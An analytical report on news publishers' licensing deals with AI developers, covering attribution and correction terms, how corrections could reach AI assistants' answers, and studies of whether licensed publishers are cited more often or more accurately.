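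Praise for accuracy in these texts usually refers to the publisher's own articles. CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) observes that OpenAI has often left its partners to describe their own credentials. AP offered "fact-based, nonpartisan news content" and Le Monde "accurate, verified, balanced news stories". Good articles make good answers more likely, but neither company vouched for how the assistant would use them.

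The Financial Times may have obtained more. Ridding referred to "appropriate safeguards in place to protect the FT's content and brand". These could include a procedure for dealing with answers that credit the newspaper with something it never reported, or they could cover only matters such as how its logo is displayed.

No announcement mentions what happens after a publisher corrects or withdraws a story. None mentions a right for publishers to have articles removed on request, or a deadline for developers to fix wrong answers. A publisher with a live feed can send the corrected version, but no developer in the table has publicly promised to stop using the old one.

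Publishers care enough about these errors to complain of them in court. Eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2024, partly over false statements that ChatGPT had attributed to them. Frank Pine, the group's executive editor, said the Mercury News "has never recommended injecting disinfectants to treat COVID".

On February 13, 2025, the Guardian joined other publishers, including The Atlantic and Vox Media, in suing the Canadian AI company Cohere. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, accused Cohere of "complete hallucinations" and contrasted it with the partners whose agreements ensured "fair compensation and attribution". The next day, the Guardian announced its deal with OpenAI. The announcement covers attribution and links but contains nothing about hallucinations.

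Developers have a reason to resist an accuracy duty. In a June 2026 speech, published as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, Sulzberger recalled that Microsoft launched Copilot with the warning "For entertainment purposes only". He thinks AI companies refuse to vouch for their products' answers partly to avoid legal liability. A developer that tells its users not to rely on an answer would take a risk by promising a publisher that the answer was right.

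Sulzberger also complained that AI companies "don't track or correct such errors". His newspaper licenses its work to Amazon, so he presumably knows what that contract requires, yet he made no exception for Amazon. This weakly suggests that the contract contains no strong correction duty, but he was attacking the industry as a whole and may not be free to describe Amazon's terms.

### OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program

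In spring 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a pitch deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program and, according to The Decoder, spoke to four people in the industry. *OpenAI looking to incorporate adtech into ChatGPT* quotes Adweek's report that the programme was open only to "select, high-quality editorial partners" and that its purpose was to help ChatGPT's users find and engage with the partners' brands and articles.

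Members would receive money, priority placement in conversations, "richer brand expression" and more prominent links. Adweek reported that part of the payment would depend on how many users engaged with the material. In return, OpenAI would get training data and permission to display the publisher's information with attribution and links. Attribution therefore appears to have been part of OpenAI's standard offer, which is consistent with how often the announcements mention it.

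OpenAI replied that Adweek's report "contains a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information", according to *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, a copy of an item in The Verge. In that reply, OpenAI didn't identify the mistakes. The details are therefore evidence of what OpenAI offered some publishers at some point, but weak evidence of what any of them signed.

Later evidence supports parts of the account. At the end of May 2024, The Atlantic announced that its deal "positions The Atlantic as a premium news source within OpenAI". The phrase resembles the deck's language but doesn't commit OpenAI to ranking the magazine above other sources. The Washington Post's wording a year later was "will highlight".

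There is better evidence that OpenAI selects its partners. When ChatGPT's search function was still new, Varun Shetty, who runs OpenAI's media partnerships, told a conference that the company had looked at the countries where people used ChatGPT most and wanted relationships with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each, according to Press Gazette. By this account, a good newspaper could miss out because it was in a small market or because OpenAI already had enough partners in the same country. Shetty did not confirm in those remarks that partners get better placement.

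If OpenAI did adopt priority placement, it could be a form of quality control. A developer that picks careful newspapers and ranks them first will probably give its users better sources than one that treats every website alike, even if, as may be true of OpenAI, it wants the newspapers for commercial reasons.

Priority placement applies to a publisher as a whole, but quality varies from article to article. If a national newspaper with a contract rewrote the Courier's Monday story and missed Wednesday's correction, priority placement would rank the outdated rewrite above the corrected original, because the Courier has no contract. Payment for engagement makes this worse, since an alarming headline about lead may attract more clicks than a correction. The Decoder also objects to OpenAI deciding which outlets count as "high quality" by criteria that outsiders cannot examine.

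Under the reported terms, priority placement is mainly promotion. OpenAI assesses a publisher's quality before admitting it, but nothing in the reported terms makes the publisher's prominence afterwards depend on accurate reporting. Readers can allow for this promotion only if they know about it, and none of OpenAI's announcements in the table mentions telling users which sources have a contract.

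### What the announcements leave out

A blank in the table doesn't prove that the contract lacks that term. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) mentions "brand attribution and audience referrals" but omits the limit on ChatGPT's summaries that Wasserstein described in a memo to staff. AP's announcement likewise omitted its reported right to revise the terms if another publisher got a better deal.

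A statement in a press release about what ChatGPT "will" do doesn't prove that OpenAI has a contractual obligation, because it may only describe how the product worked at the time, and the contract may let OpenAI change the product.

Still, the silence about accuracy and correction is probably some evidence that the deals lack such duties. A publisher that had won a correction duty would have good reason to announce it, because it would reassure journalists and subscribers who dislike the deal. Wasserstein had such an audience. In her memo, she complains that platforms "present nonsense information as fact", and a few paragraphs later she lists attribution, shorter summaries and links as the ways the contract protects Vox Media's work. An accuracy duty would have answered her complaint, but she doesn't list one. IAB's drafting guide also omits accuracy and correction, which suggests that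 such clauses are not routine.

Public statements about these deals are more likely to have left out general clauses than specific ones. For example, licences often restrict how the buyer may use the seller's name, and a publisher might invoke such a restriction after an AI product gives an embarrassing answer. Executives seldom mention standard legal wording, so its absence from a press release is very weak evidence that the contract lacks it.

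### The arguments over secrecy

Non-disclosure agreements usually bind publishers that receive money from technology platforms, according to CJR. Both sides have sound commercial reasons for secrecy. AP's reported right to better terms gives OpenAI a strong motive to conceal what it pays others, because AP could claim any higher price. A publisher that sells to several developers may not want the next buyer to learn how little the last one paid. Simon, writing in a personal capacity on the Reuters Institute's website, argues for more openness but concedes that companies are entitled to keep their terms secret.

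Simon's case for disclosure starts with fairness. Training on news may also improve a model at other tasks, a benefit he calls the data's "transfer value". Without outside scrutiny, nobody can tell whether the price reflects that value. A large publisher can hire economists to estimate it, but a small one may have to take an offer it can't assess. AI start-ups face a similar problem as buyers, and Simon warns that those unsure of a fair price may scrape the articles instead. Regulators and researchers also can't judge how the deals affect the supply of information without knowing what they contain.

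Most of this concerns money, and so does the commercial case for secrecy, which is much weaker for terms about conduct. OpenAI could publish a promise to act on corrections within a day without revealing any prices. It might prefer not to, because every other publisher would then ask for the same promise and users might hold the company to it. Both would be disadvantages for OpenAI, but readers would benefit from them.

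Some publishers reveal a little about their contracts when they report on their partners. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) ends by disclosing Axios's own deal with OpenAI, including OpenAI's access to part of its archives. AP attaches a similar note to its reporting on OpenAI. Readers can learn from these notes that the publisher may have a conflict of interest, but someone who reads the same journalism in ChatGPT can't learn from them what OpenAI has promised to do with it.

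Publishers may get around the secrecy by agreeing on terms in advance. SPUR, a coalition whose founders include the Guardian and the BBC, wants common standards for AI licences. More than 40 organisations, including the New York Times, had recently joined it by October 2026, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the New York Times, said the paper wants standards "that are not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

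## What would an AI company have to do to honour a correction?

None of the ten announcements promises that an AI assistant will stop repeating a claim once the publisher has corrected it. Keeping such a promise would be mostly routine engineering when the assistant works from a stored copy of the article, but much harder when the model learned the claim in training.

### How a correction reaches an answer

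Suppose the Eastport Courier corrects its story at noon on Wednesday and removes Hillside from the list of schools with lead in their water. Four things then have to happen before an assistant gives the right answer.

1. The Courier changes the article itself. If it only publishes a separate notice and leaves the old page alone, the assistant may never connect the two.
2. The AI developer's system learns of the change. Either the Courier's feed sends the new version, or the developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, returns to the page and finds different text.
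3. The system replaces its stored copy. Retrieval systems commonly cut articles into passages and index each one separately, so the system must replace every affected passage and any summary it made from the old text.
4. When someone asks about the water, the system finds the new passage and the model reports it correctly.

A system that fetches the live page for every question can skip steps 2 and 3. One that refreshes stored copies once a day may use the old text for up to 24 hours after a correction, or 12 hours on average. In *News content licensing for AI*, Duque (2026) advises buyers to ask how quickly new articles arrive and whether corrections pass through the feed automatically. Duque says buyers rarely ask about corrections, but Duque's company, Newstex, sells such feeds and so has an interest in raising the question.

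The assistant may also answer without searching. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that searches take time and computing power, so assistants decide case by case whether to run one. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

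OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. If an assistant doesn't search on Friday, it won't retrieve the Courier's correction, however quickly the developer updated its copy.

### Other copies of the same error

The Courier can correct its own page, but the same article may appear on a news portal or on the site of a newspaper that bought it. An assistant may not recognise these as copies. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes Perplexity crediting the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies such as AFP. If AFP corrected one of those stories, a system that treated RTBF as the author would have no obvious basis for discounting RTBF's copy.

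Deduplication software removes duplicate articles and keeps only one version, which may be the uncorrected one. Newstex's *Editorial content licensing for AI training and grounding* lists deduplication errors among the common problems with licensed content.

Even a single publisher can lose track of its copies. In 2011 a column that Reuters had to withdraw stayed unchanged on its website for a couple of hours, according to The Baron's *Reuters changes kill rule after embarrassing error* (2011). The site held two versions of the column. Editors could alter the one on the blog platform but could only delete the one that the wire system had posted automatically, Poynter (2011) reported.

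Rewritten stories are harder to trace than copies. If a regional newspaper reported the Hillside finding in its own words, its article shares no identifier with the Courier's and may share no sentences. An assistant that finds five articles naming Hillside and one clearing it may repeat what the five say, even though they all rely on the Courier's original mistake.

The model can also misreport a correct page. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, even though the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. The BBC/EBU toolkit doesn't give a cause, but the model probably relied on what it had learned in training.

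### Claims that a model has already learned

A trained model has no entry for Hillside that an engineer could change from "lead" to "no lead" in seconds, as they could in a database. The next model may also learn the error if its training data contains several old copies of the article and only one corrected version.

Developers have four main ways to deal with this.

The developer can **make retrieval override memory** by supplying the current article and training or instructing the model to rely on it over anything the model learned earlier. This can take effect at once, but only when the assistant searches. The answer about the Pope also suggests that a model can cite a correct page and still not use the information on it.

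A software filter can check a draft answer before the user sees it. A crude filter that blocks any sentence linking Hillside with lead would also block the statement that Hillside has no lead problem. A second model could instead compare the draft with the correction, but this would add cost and delay, and that model could also make mistakes.

The developer could train the model further on the corrected text. Doing this for every correction would be expensive, so the developer would probably train on corrections in batches, which would be too late for most news. The model may also learn the corrected sentence but still repeat the old claim when someone words the question differently.

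In **model editing**, engineers find the parameters that most affect a particular statement and change only those. This suits short, isolated facts better than news, where one correction often has several consequences. An edited model might output that Hillside's water is fine and still output that three schools failed the test. Many edits can also interfere with one another or damage unrelated knowledge.

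A developer could also keep a list of corrections and give the model any relevant one along with the user's question. The old claim would remain in the model, but the model could use the correction when it answered. A publisher is therefore more likely to get a promise about what the assistant tells users than a promise to erase a claim from the model.

### Turning "accurate" into tests

A promise of "accurate" answers is hard to enforce until the parties agree on what counts as a mistake. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have a toolkit that sorts AI assistants' mistakes into specific types, each with a definition and examples. They built it from a study in which 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

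The table restates five of those types as questions for a tester and applies them to Friday's answer about Eastport. That answer said the Courier had reported illegal levels of lead in most of the town's schools, including Hillside.

| Criterion | Question for the tester | Friday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the source | Does the article say this, with the same meaning? | Fails: the Courier never reported "most" |
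| Up-to-date information | Is the claim still true? | Fails: Hillside's water is fine |
| Support from the source | Does the linked page contain the claim? | Fails: the corrected page clears Hillside |
| Access to the source | Can the reader open the specific article? | Passes if the link leads to the story |
| Credit for syndicated work | Does the answer name the original producer? | Passes: the Courier did the reporting |

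Some of these questions leave room for argument. When ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", an evaluator at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the source suggested he lacked "preparation". The evaluator called the difference a very relevant nuance, but a developer could reasonably defend "experience" as a fair paraphrase.

Corrections are easier to test because the publisher can state exactly which claim the assistant should stop repeating. They don't cover articles that were right when published and have since gone out of date. Copilot, for example, told users that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, based on a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that it cited accurately. CBC had nothing to correct, so only a general duty to keep answers current would have helped.

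### What news agencies ask of ordinary customers

News agencies have long had to correct stories that other companies have already published. A contract dated 17 September 2025 between AFP (2025) and the Lebanese broadcaster Télé Liban, available on a Lebanese government website, contains terms that no AI developer has publicly accepted. For $2,000 a month, Télé Liban receives AFP's news and agrees to:

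- act promptly on corrections and publish the latest version;
- remove withdrawn items immediately, including from its archives;
- make all reasonable efforts to tell its audience that a story has changed;
- name an editorial contact for correction notices.

AFP can send these notices by email. They count as received within the hour if they are sent during business hours, and otherwise at the start of the next business day. The contract calls the correction duties "essential obligations" and also forbids Télé Liban from editing AFP's material in a way that distorts its meaning. That restriction is close to a duty of accuracy.

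AFP can end the contract if Télé Liban does not fix a breach within 15 days of a written warning, which is slow for news. It can end the contract at once for repeated breaches. Télé Liban also has a reason to act sooner, because AFP normally covers a customer's losses if AFP's material infringes someone's copyright, but not if the customer keeps using an item after AFP has told them to withdraw it.

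The contract also bars Télé Liban from training models on AFP's material and requires its AI tools to delete each item once the 30-day display period ends. This time limit offers some protection against a missed correction, because the tool eventually has to delete the uncorrected copy.

IFCN's *Criteria 6.5* sets out the detailed corrections procedure that Reuters filed with the fact-checking network. A corrected story replaces the original under the same story number, with a line at the top explaining the change. If Reuters withdraws a story, it deletes the story from its desktop products, and its online desk asks customers with websites to remove it too. Some customers' software relies on the explanatory lines to route stories, so an AI developer could build on existing signals.

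The Associated Press also flags corrections in notes to editors and in metadata, the machine-readable information attached to a story. According to a copy of its standards, Associated Press' *Telling the Story*, if an error dates from a previous day, the AP asks subscribers that used it to carry the correction. The Reuters and AP documents describe the agencies' practices and requests, not their customer contracts, which may be stricter.

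No AI deal is publicly known to adopt any of these terms. AFP's contract with Mistral is the most likely to do so, since AFP already had suitable wording. Mistral AI announced that AFP's stories would keep Le Chat's answers "grounded in reliable, up-to-date information", but the contract is secret. The contract can't copy the terms Télé Liban accepted unchanged, because those forbid feeding AFP's unaltered stories to a public chatbot. The correction clause may therefore have changed too.

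### A specimen correction duty

The following clause is an illustration. It comes from no known contract, and its numbers are only examples.

1. **Notice.** The publisher sends each correction to an automated address that the developer monitors day and night. The notice identifies the article, the claim to stop repeating and the new wording. The developer counts as having received it within one hour.
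2. **Deadline.** Within four hours of receipt, the developer replaces its stored copies of the article, including identical copies from other websites. If the publisher withdraws the whole article, the developer removes them within one hour.
3. **Test.** The next day, an independent tester asks the assistant 100 differently worded questions about the corrected point. An answer fails if it presents the old claim as true. It passes if it mentions the old claim and explains that the publisher corrected it.
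4. **Error threshold.** The developer complies if no more than two of the 100 answers fail.

Suppose the Courier sends a notice when it corrects the Hillside story at noon on Wednesday. The developer counts as having received it by 1 pm and has until 5 pm to act. But its system does not act on the notice and refreshes its copies only at 9 am each day. When a parent asks about the water at 6 pm, the assistant uses that morning's copy and names Hillside. The developer is an hour past its deadline, and the old text will stay in use until 9 am on Thursday, 21 hours after the correction.

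A 3 pm refresh would have produced the right answer. If the refresh were equally likely to happen at any time of day, there would be a 6 in 24 chance of it happening between noon and 6 pm, so a 6 pm answer would rely on the old text 75% of the time. The developer could avoid this by removing the article as soon as the notice arrives and restoring the corrected version later. With a 24-hour deadline, the wrong answer at 6 pm would not break any promise about stored copies. If the contract only required the developer to act "promptly", the parties would be left to argue about whether it had.

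The corrected text arrived on Thursday morning, so the daily refresh can't be the reason an assistant still names Hillside on Friday. The error must have come from somewhere else, such as another newspaper's rewrite or the model's memory. A developer could replace every copy of the Courier's article on time and its assistant could still name Hillside, so the clause needs to require a test of the assistant's answers as well as set a deadline for replacing copies.

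The threshold allows for some variation between answers. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of failing, the developer would pass about 92% of such tests. With a 5% chance, it would pass about 12%. Testing every correction with 100 questions could be costly for a publisher that issues many, so the parties might test only a random sample of corrections.

The clause also has to specify what happens when other newspapers make the same claim. If the developer had to stop repeating the claim whatever the source, a publisher could suppress accurate reporting by withdrawing its own story, perhaps under pressure from an advertiser or a threatened lawsuit. A narrower clause would stop the assistant from crediting the claim to the Courier and require it to mention the correction when it uses another article that relies on the Courier's reporting. If another newspaper had done its own tests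 and found lead in Hillside's water, the assistant could still report that.

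## Are licensed publishers cited more often or more accurately?

Several groups have tested how often AI assistants cite news publishers and whether they get the citations right. ChatGPT cites OpenAI's licensees more often than other news publishers, probably in part because of the deals. There is no good evidence that a deal has made any assistant's answers more accurate.

### Can an assistant recognise a licensed article?

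A deal could plausibly improve accuracy. A direct feed gives the developer the publisher's own text, the date and the address of the original page, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on whatever copy a crawler found.

The Tow Center tested this in February 2025, as part of a larger experiment described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each of ten randomly selected articles per publisher. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was feasible, since a Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

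The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts it was given, but only 15 of its answers indicated uncertainty.

Some of the publishers had deals with the companies behind the tools. The table compares three of these publishers with one that had no deal.

| Publisher | Tool | Relationship | Result |
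|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Chronicle | ChatGPT | Licensed through its owner, Hearst | Identified 1 of 10, without a web address |
| Time | ChatGPT and Perplexity | Deals with both developers | Among the best results for any publisher, but not perfect |
| Texas Tribune | Perplexity Pro | Partner of Perplexity | Cited syndicated copies for 3 of 10 |
| National Geographic | Perplexity (free version) | No deal, and blocks Perplexity's crawler | Identified 10 of 10 |

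These results show that a deal doesn't guarantee correct citation, but ten articles are too few to show whether a deal helps. A score of one in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from just above zero to about 45%. ChatGPT averaged 33% across all 20 publishers. If it had a 33% chance of identifying each Chronicle article, it would still identify one or none of the ten about 11% of the time, and about two of 20 publishers would score that low by chance. Reliably distinguishing a 33% success rate from a 50% one would take roughly 130 articles from licensed publishers and another 130 from unlicensed ones.

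The Tow Center published its data, so others can pool the licensed publishers for a stronger comparison. That comparison would still be limited, because the researchers gave each excerpt to each tool only once and warn that a second run would probably produce different answers. The task was also unusual, since people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and it tested attribution rather than the accuracy duty.

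CJR also asked Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, whether the AI companies had committed to presenting their partners' work accurately. Howard said that was the intention, but that they had not committed to being 100% accurate. This is one of the few public statements about accuracy terms by a publisher with a licensing deal, and it is consistent with the deal announcements, which include no such terms.

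No repeat of the experiment with licensed publishers appears to be public. The original experiment's error rates date from early 2025, so they can serve as a baseline but don't show how accurate current assistants are.

### Errors in ordinary news answers

The largest test of how AI assistants answer everyday news questions is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the BBC and EBU toolkit. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

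They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and some answers had both. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

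This study doesn't test the effect of licensing, though it is sometimes quoted in arguments about it. All the participants were public broadcasters, and the journalists did not compare outlets with deals against outlets without them. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, such as "Use DW sources where possible". The assistants did not always comply, but the request affected which outlets they cited, so the answers can't show which ones they would have chosen without it.

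When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact and credited Radio France. It linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, but the video contained none of the information. A licensed feed could label the segment as satire and supply the correct link, but the model would still have to take the label into account.

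The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own assessments fell from 51% to 37%. Assistants can evidently improve within months for reasons unrelated to any one publisher's contract, so a newspaper that signed a deal in that period might wrongly credit the deal for the improvement.

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters want to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later international round appears to be public. More recent tests measure other things. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines in August 2026. One question asked why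 Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging about accuracy in 2026, but a chatbot that rejects a famous falsehood can still get the details of a local newspaper's story wrong.

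*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news answers, scores cited sources by type, such as scholarly or journalistic, and by whether a state controls the outlet. It doesn't record which outlets have licences. Adding that information would allow a comparison of licensed and unlicensed outlets with little extra work, since the benchmark already extracts the sources from each answer.

### The 48% gap on ChatGPT

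There is more evidence about how often AI assistants cite licensed publishers than about how accurately they do. The largest count is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher websites. The citations came from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and three of Google's.

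On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received an average of 10.2 citations each, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without one. The study's headline figure of 48% more citations comes from this difference.

The average covers only pages that an assistant cited at least once. Suppose ChatGPT cites 100 of the Eastport Courier's pages ten times each and 200 of a rival's pages six times each. The rival has more citations in total, 1,200 against 1,000, but the Courier has the higher average. The 48% therefore reflects how often ChatGPT cites a page that it cites at all, not how likely it is to cite a given article.

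Only 5.1% of the citations to licensed publishers were to dated news articles, while 58.8% were to lists of best products, buying guides, money advice and product reviews. The most-cited pages included software reviews on TechRadar and insurance guides on Forbes Advisor. The Courier's report on lead in the water belongs with the dated news articles, which ChatGPT may treat differently from insurance guides.

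The companies behind the study, PressRanger and OtterlyAI, both benefit when marketers take an interest in AI citations. PressRanger distributes press releases and helps clients find journalists, and OtterlyAI monitors how often brands appear in AI answers. If OtterlyAI's figures come from questions that marketers chose to monitor, that would help to explain the many buying guides in the data.

The study describes its findings as "association, not causation". It reports checking the ChatGPT result by comparing each licensed publisher with unlicensed ones that had a similar number of citations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, points out that the companies have not published how they selected comparable publishers. Matching publishers by citations can also hide part of a deal's effect if the deal itself increases citations.

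### Did the deals cause it?

OpenAI mostly signed well-known publishers with large audiences, which ChatGPT might have cited often even without a deal. In the study's Copilot figures, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity received between 61% and 85% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers, although none of those companies owns Copilot. The study attributes this gap to the publishers' size, which could also explain the smaller gap of 48% on ChatGPT.

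*Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a separate count by BuzzStream, supports this explanation. BuzzStream, which sells public-relations software, examined about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also made up seven of the ten most-cited news sites across all four products. BuzzStream also argues that deals shouldn't affect citations, because deals typically supply training data and citations come from live searches. That argument is weak for OpenAI, because many of its deal announcements expressly cover displaying publishers' content in ChatGPT's answers.

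In the OtterlyAI and PressRanger study, publishers that signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but 45% more on the other platforms. If an unlicensed page gets 100 citations on each platform, a page from one of these publishers gets 145 elsewhere and 212 on ChatGPT. A publisher's general popularity can explain the 145, but something specific to ChatGPT has to explain the additional 67, an increase of about 46%.

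The same comparison shows almost no advantage for publishers that signed with other developers. Those that signed only with Perplexity did 6 percentage points better on Perplexity than elsewhere, and those that signed only with Google did no better on Google's products. In AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, Google's licensees did slightly worse than comparable publishers without a deal. BuzzStream found no citations of AP in Gemini, although AP supplies Gemini with real-time news. Gemini may use the feed without naming AP, or the questions in the sample may not have called for it.

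**Search rank** could also produce the gap. Assistants are more likely to cite pages near the top of their search results, so a publisher with hundreds of highly ranked buying guides would be cited often with or without a contract. This would explain a difference between ChatGPT and other platforms only if their search systems ranked pages differently, which they may well do. A study could test this by recording each page's rank as well as its citations.

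**Crawler access** greatly affects how often chatbots cite some publishers. The BBC does not appear in ChatGPT's answers because it blocks OpenAI's crawler, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it respects that choice. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that over 14 days, xAI's Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The paper attributes the difference partly to how far each developer respects publishers' restrictions.

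A deal usually removes such a block, which could increase citations, but a publisher can also unblock the crawler without a deal. Crawler access probably explains less of the 48% than of the BBC's absence, because pages that ChatGPT never cites aren't included in the average. It may still contribute to the 48% indirectly, since citations that would have gone to the BBC go to other sources instead.

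The remaining explanation is **preferential placement**. OpenAI may have designed ChatGPT to favour its partners, as it reportedly offered to do in its pitch to publishers. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) describes large feature boxes that ChatGPT displays for licensed articles in response to some questions. The boxes are direct evidence that ChatGPT displays partners' articles more prominently, but they don't show that its search also selects those articles more often.

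### The same newspapers, different assistants

German newspapers provide a better test of preferential placement, because researchers can compare the same outlet across different products. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into other software. Over five weeks, they collected more than 24,000 answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries.

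Welt and Bild, two newspapers owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, received about 13% of all references on the website but only 2% through the API, according to The Decoder. Welt was the most-cited source on the website but only the 61st most-cited through the API. The papers' fame and audience were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

A general preference for established media over obscure sites would explain only part of the Axel Springer papers' advantage on the website. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% through the API, nearly a threefold difference, but the Axel Springer papers' share was more than six times as high on the website. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference between the two products, and the researchers found no consistent pattern for traditional news outlets as a whole.

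Another German study, by the think tank Agora, found a similar pattern. It asked five AI products for the day's news on subjects such as migration and climate, and analysed 4,811 citations. Fink & Fuchs, a communications agency, reports that ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity most often cited the public news service Tagesschau, Claude cited ZDFheute and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. Agora suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer, Welt's publisher, may be one reason ChatGPT cited Welt so often.

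British evidence is less favourable to this explanation. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025. ChatGPT cited the Guardian, an OpenAI licensee, in 58% of its answers, according to IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026). Gemini cited it nearly as often, in 53% of answers. The Guardian's share of links to news publishers was higher on Gemini (37%) than on ChatGPT (27%), as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. A contract with OpenAI can't explain the Guardian's success on a Google product. The BBC was missing from both tools' answers, which would have helped any large British newspaper with a free website.

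An older count also shows that the publishers ChatGPT cites most are not necessarily those that sold display rights. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and AP 12.2%, but the announcement of AP's first deal with OpenAI mentioned no display rights.

The evidence that licensing has some effect on ChatGPT therefore comes mainly from two comparisons, one involving publishers that signed only with OpenAI and the other Axel Springer's German papers. Both control for fame and suggest an advantage specific to ChatGPT. Neither shows how large that advantage is for a typical licensee, and Axel Springer may have negotiated better terms than most.

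### What is a citation worth without a click?

Publishers can earn money from a citation if the reader follows it to a page with advertising or a subscription offer. OpenAI's licensees had a click-through rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of other publishers, according to figures Buttle cites from TollBit, a company that tracks AI crawlers and sells publishers tools for charging them. The feature boxes probably help, although well-known publishers may attract more clicks anyway.

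Despite that advantage, the click-through rate for sites with AI deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth, according to TollBit figures in Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. That was still about five times the rate for AI tools in general, which was 0.27% by the end of the year.

At that level, a 48% increase in citations makes little difference to traffic. A licensed publisher that went from 10,000 appearances a month to 14,800 would gain about 64 visits a month at a click-through rate of 1.33%. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from ChatGPT rose by more than 200% during 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the page views that publishers received from other sites.

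The best causal evidence about clicks concerns Google. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 US desktop users of Chrome, whose searches were tracked by a browser extension for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see Google as usual and others to see it with the AI Overviews removed by the extension. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or evaded the extension that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

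For searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%, or 230 per 1,000 such searches. For searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, as they should have if the random assignment worked. A June 2026 revision of the paper put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

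Random assignment matters here because Google shows overviews for only some kinds of question. An earlier Pew Research Center study found that people who saw an AI summary clicked on a traditional link 8% of the time, half as often as people who did not see one, as Fortune (2025) reported. That comparison could not separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the question. Similarly, counts of how often licensed and unlicensed publishers are cited cannot separate the effect of a license from other differences between the two groups.

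The experiment found no evidence for Google's argument that the clicks that remain are more valuable. Visitors in both groups stayed on publishers' sites for similar lengths of time and left at similar rates, according to ProMarket. Hiding the overviews also didn't make people less satisfied with their searches.

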